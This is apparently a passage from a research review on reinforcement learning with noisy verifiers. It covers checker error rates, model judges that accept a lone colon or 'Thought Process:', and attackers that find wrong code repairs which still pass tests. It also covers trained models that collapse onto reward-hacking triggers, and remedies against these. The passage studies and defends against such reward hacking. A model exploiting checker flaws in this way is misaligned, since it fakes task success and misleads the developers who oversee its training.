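Extra training before RLVR could change this. Rahman and colleagues trained Llama3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on 43,500 problems with full reasoning, after which it improved under RLVR even when 70% of the answer keys were wrong. Training on the reasoning examples without the extra text was not enough. The difference between the model families therefore seems to come mainly from what the models learned before RLVR. This also limits how far the evidence on noise extends, since 44 of the 46 model-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review used Qwen.

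### How often real checkers are wrong

Programs that compare mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting right ones. Huang and colleagues found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that such programs rejected 7% to 14% of right answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% in general science, where answers vary more in form. Almost all the mathematical answers they accepted were right. How many right answers a program rejects also depends on its settings. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin tested four configurations on rewritten versions of correct answers, such as 0.5 for 1/2. The strictest accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient 95.2%.

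Two studies in the review give both error rates needed to calculate J. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards* (Cai and colleagues) compared a rule-based program with a language model on MATH-500. *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri and colleagues) measured the specialised reward model AceMath-7B-RM on a set that included artificially corrupted answers.

| Checker | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J | Study |
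|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 | Cai and colleagues |
| Language model | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 | Cai and colleagues |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 | El Mansouri and colleagues |

Software tests usually err in the other direction and accept wrong code, because no set of tests covers every case. Rajan's *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* used an automated attacker to look for wrong repairs that would pass. The attacker succeeded on 28.5% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for software repair. But who wrote a checker can matter as much as what kind of checker it is. When a language model wrote the tests, 61.9% were defective and rejected even the official repair.

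Some model judges accept answers with no content. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao and colleagues gave judges a single symbol, such as a colon, or a stock opening phrase in place of an answer. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. When they used a vulnerable judge as the checker in training, 94% of the trained model's answers were eventually just the words "Thought Process:". Adding more judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because judges share many errors.

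Developers usually measure these rates on a fixed set of answers, which may not predict the rates later in training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a model judge caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. The study did not involve training, but a checker could similarly miss more wrong answers as the model being trained improves.

However, models don't always learn to exploit false positives. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang trained a model using incomplete software tests. The rewards were higher than they should have been, but the model's accuracy on other problems was unaffected, and the checker's errors did not become more common over 800 steps.

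### Remedies for different errors

Developers have tested most remedies on only one kind of error.

| Remedy | Errors in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting for known error rates (Cai and colleagues) | Right answers rejected for their format | Score of 31.2 instead of 20.4 |
| A second check of rejected answers | Real false negatives | 2.6 to 2.8 points higher |
| Replacing doubtful keys with the model's majority answer | Wrong answer keys | 3.6 to 3.9 points higher on average |
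| Retraining a judge on texts it wrongly accepts | Learnable false positives | Prevented all eight collapses |
| A perfect checker at every tenth step (Egashira and colleagues) | Learnable false positives | Turned plateaus into delays, but did not stop a collapse |

The first remedy resembles loss correction for noisy labels. In GRPO, developers must apply it after dividing by the standard deviation, because the division would otherwise cancel it. One version requires only the false-negative rate, which a developer can estimate by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small second checker. With real checkers, the correction improved Cai and colleagues' results by just 1.2 to 2.8 points. On Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys, it failed even with the true error rates, because it assumes the same rates for every question.

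The second remedy, Xu and colleagues' *TinyV*, passes every rejected answer to a small language model and adds only 6% to the time per step. It can reduce false negatives but may add false positives, and Xu and colleagues did not report how many it adds.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, developed the third. They noticed that early in training, a model's most common answer becomes more accurate even on questions with wrong keys, because what it learns from other questions carries over. Their method replaces a key with the model's most common answer once that answer's share is rising and it has been the most common for most of the training so far. The method also helps with keys that the model never produces, which give no reward, so the model learns nothing from the question. With 800 training problems, half of which had such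 keys, it raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 36.1% to 44.9%. But if the model keeps making the same mistake, the method can replace a correct key with that mistake.

Defences against learnable false positives try to remove the trigger or make it useless. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu searched for texts that judges wrongly accepted and retrained the judges to reject them. A new search still found texts that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time, so developers may need to repeat the process. Egashira and colleagues replaced a faulty checker with a perfect one at every second step. This prevented the collapse with "python", but the model usually kept the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested any defence against such errors during training, each on one task or a few models.

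A developer without a perfect checker for training can have people re-mark a small sample of the answers it accepts. Egashira and colleagues used a checker that accepted near misses. It eventually rewarded almost every answer Qwen gave, though only 69% were right, so a sample of 50 accepted answers would have included about 15 wrong ones. The sample has to come from the model's latest answers, because early in training the model may not have found what triggers the wrong rewards.
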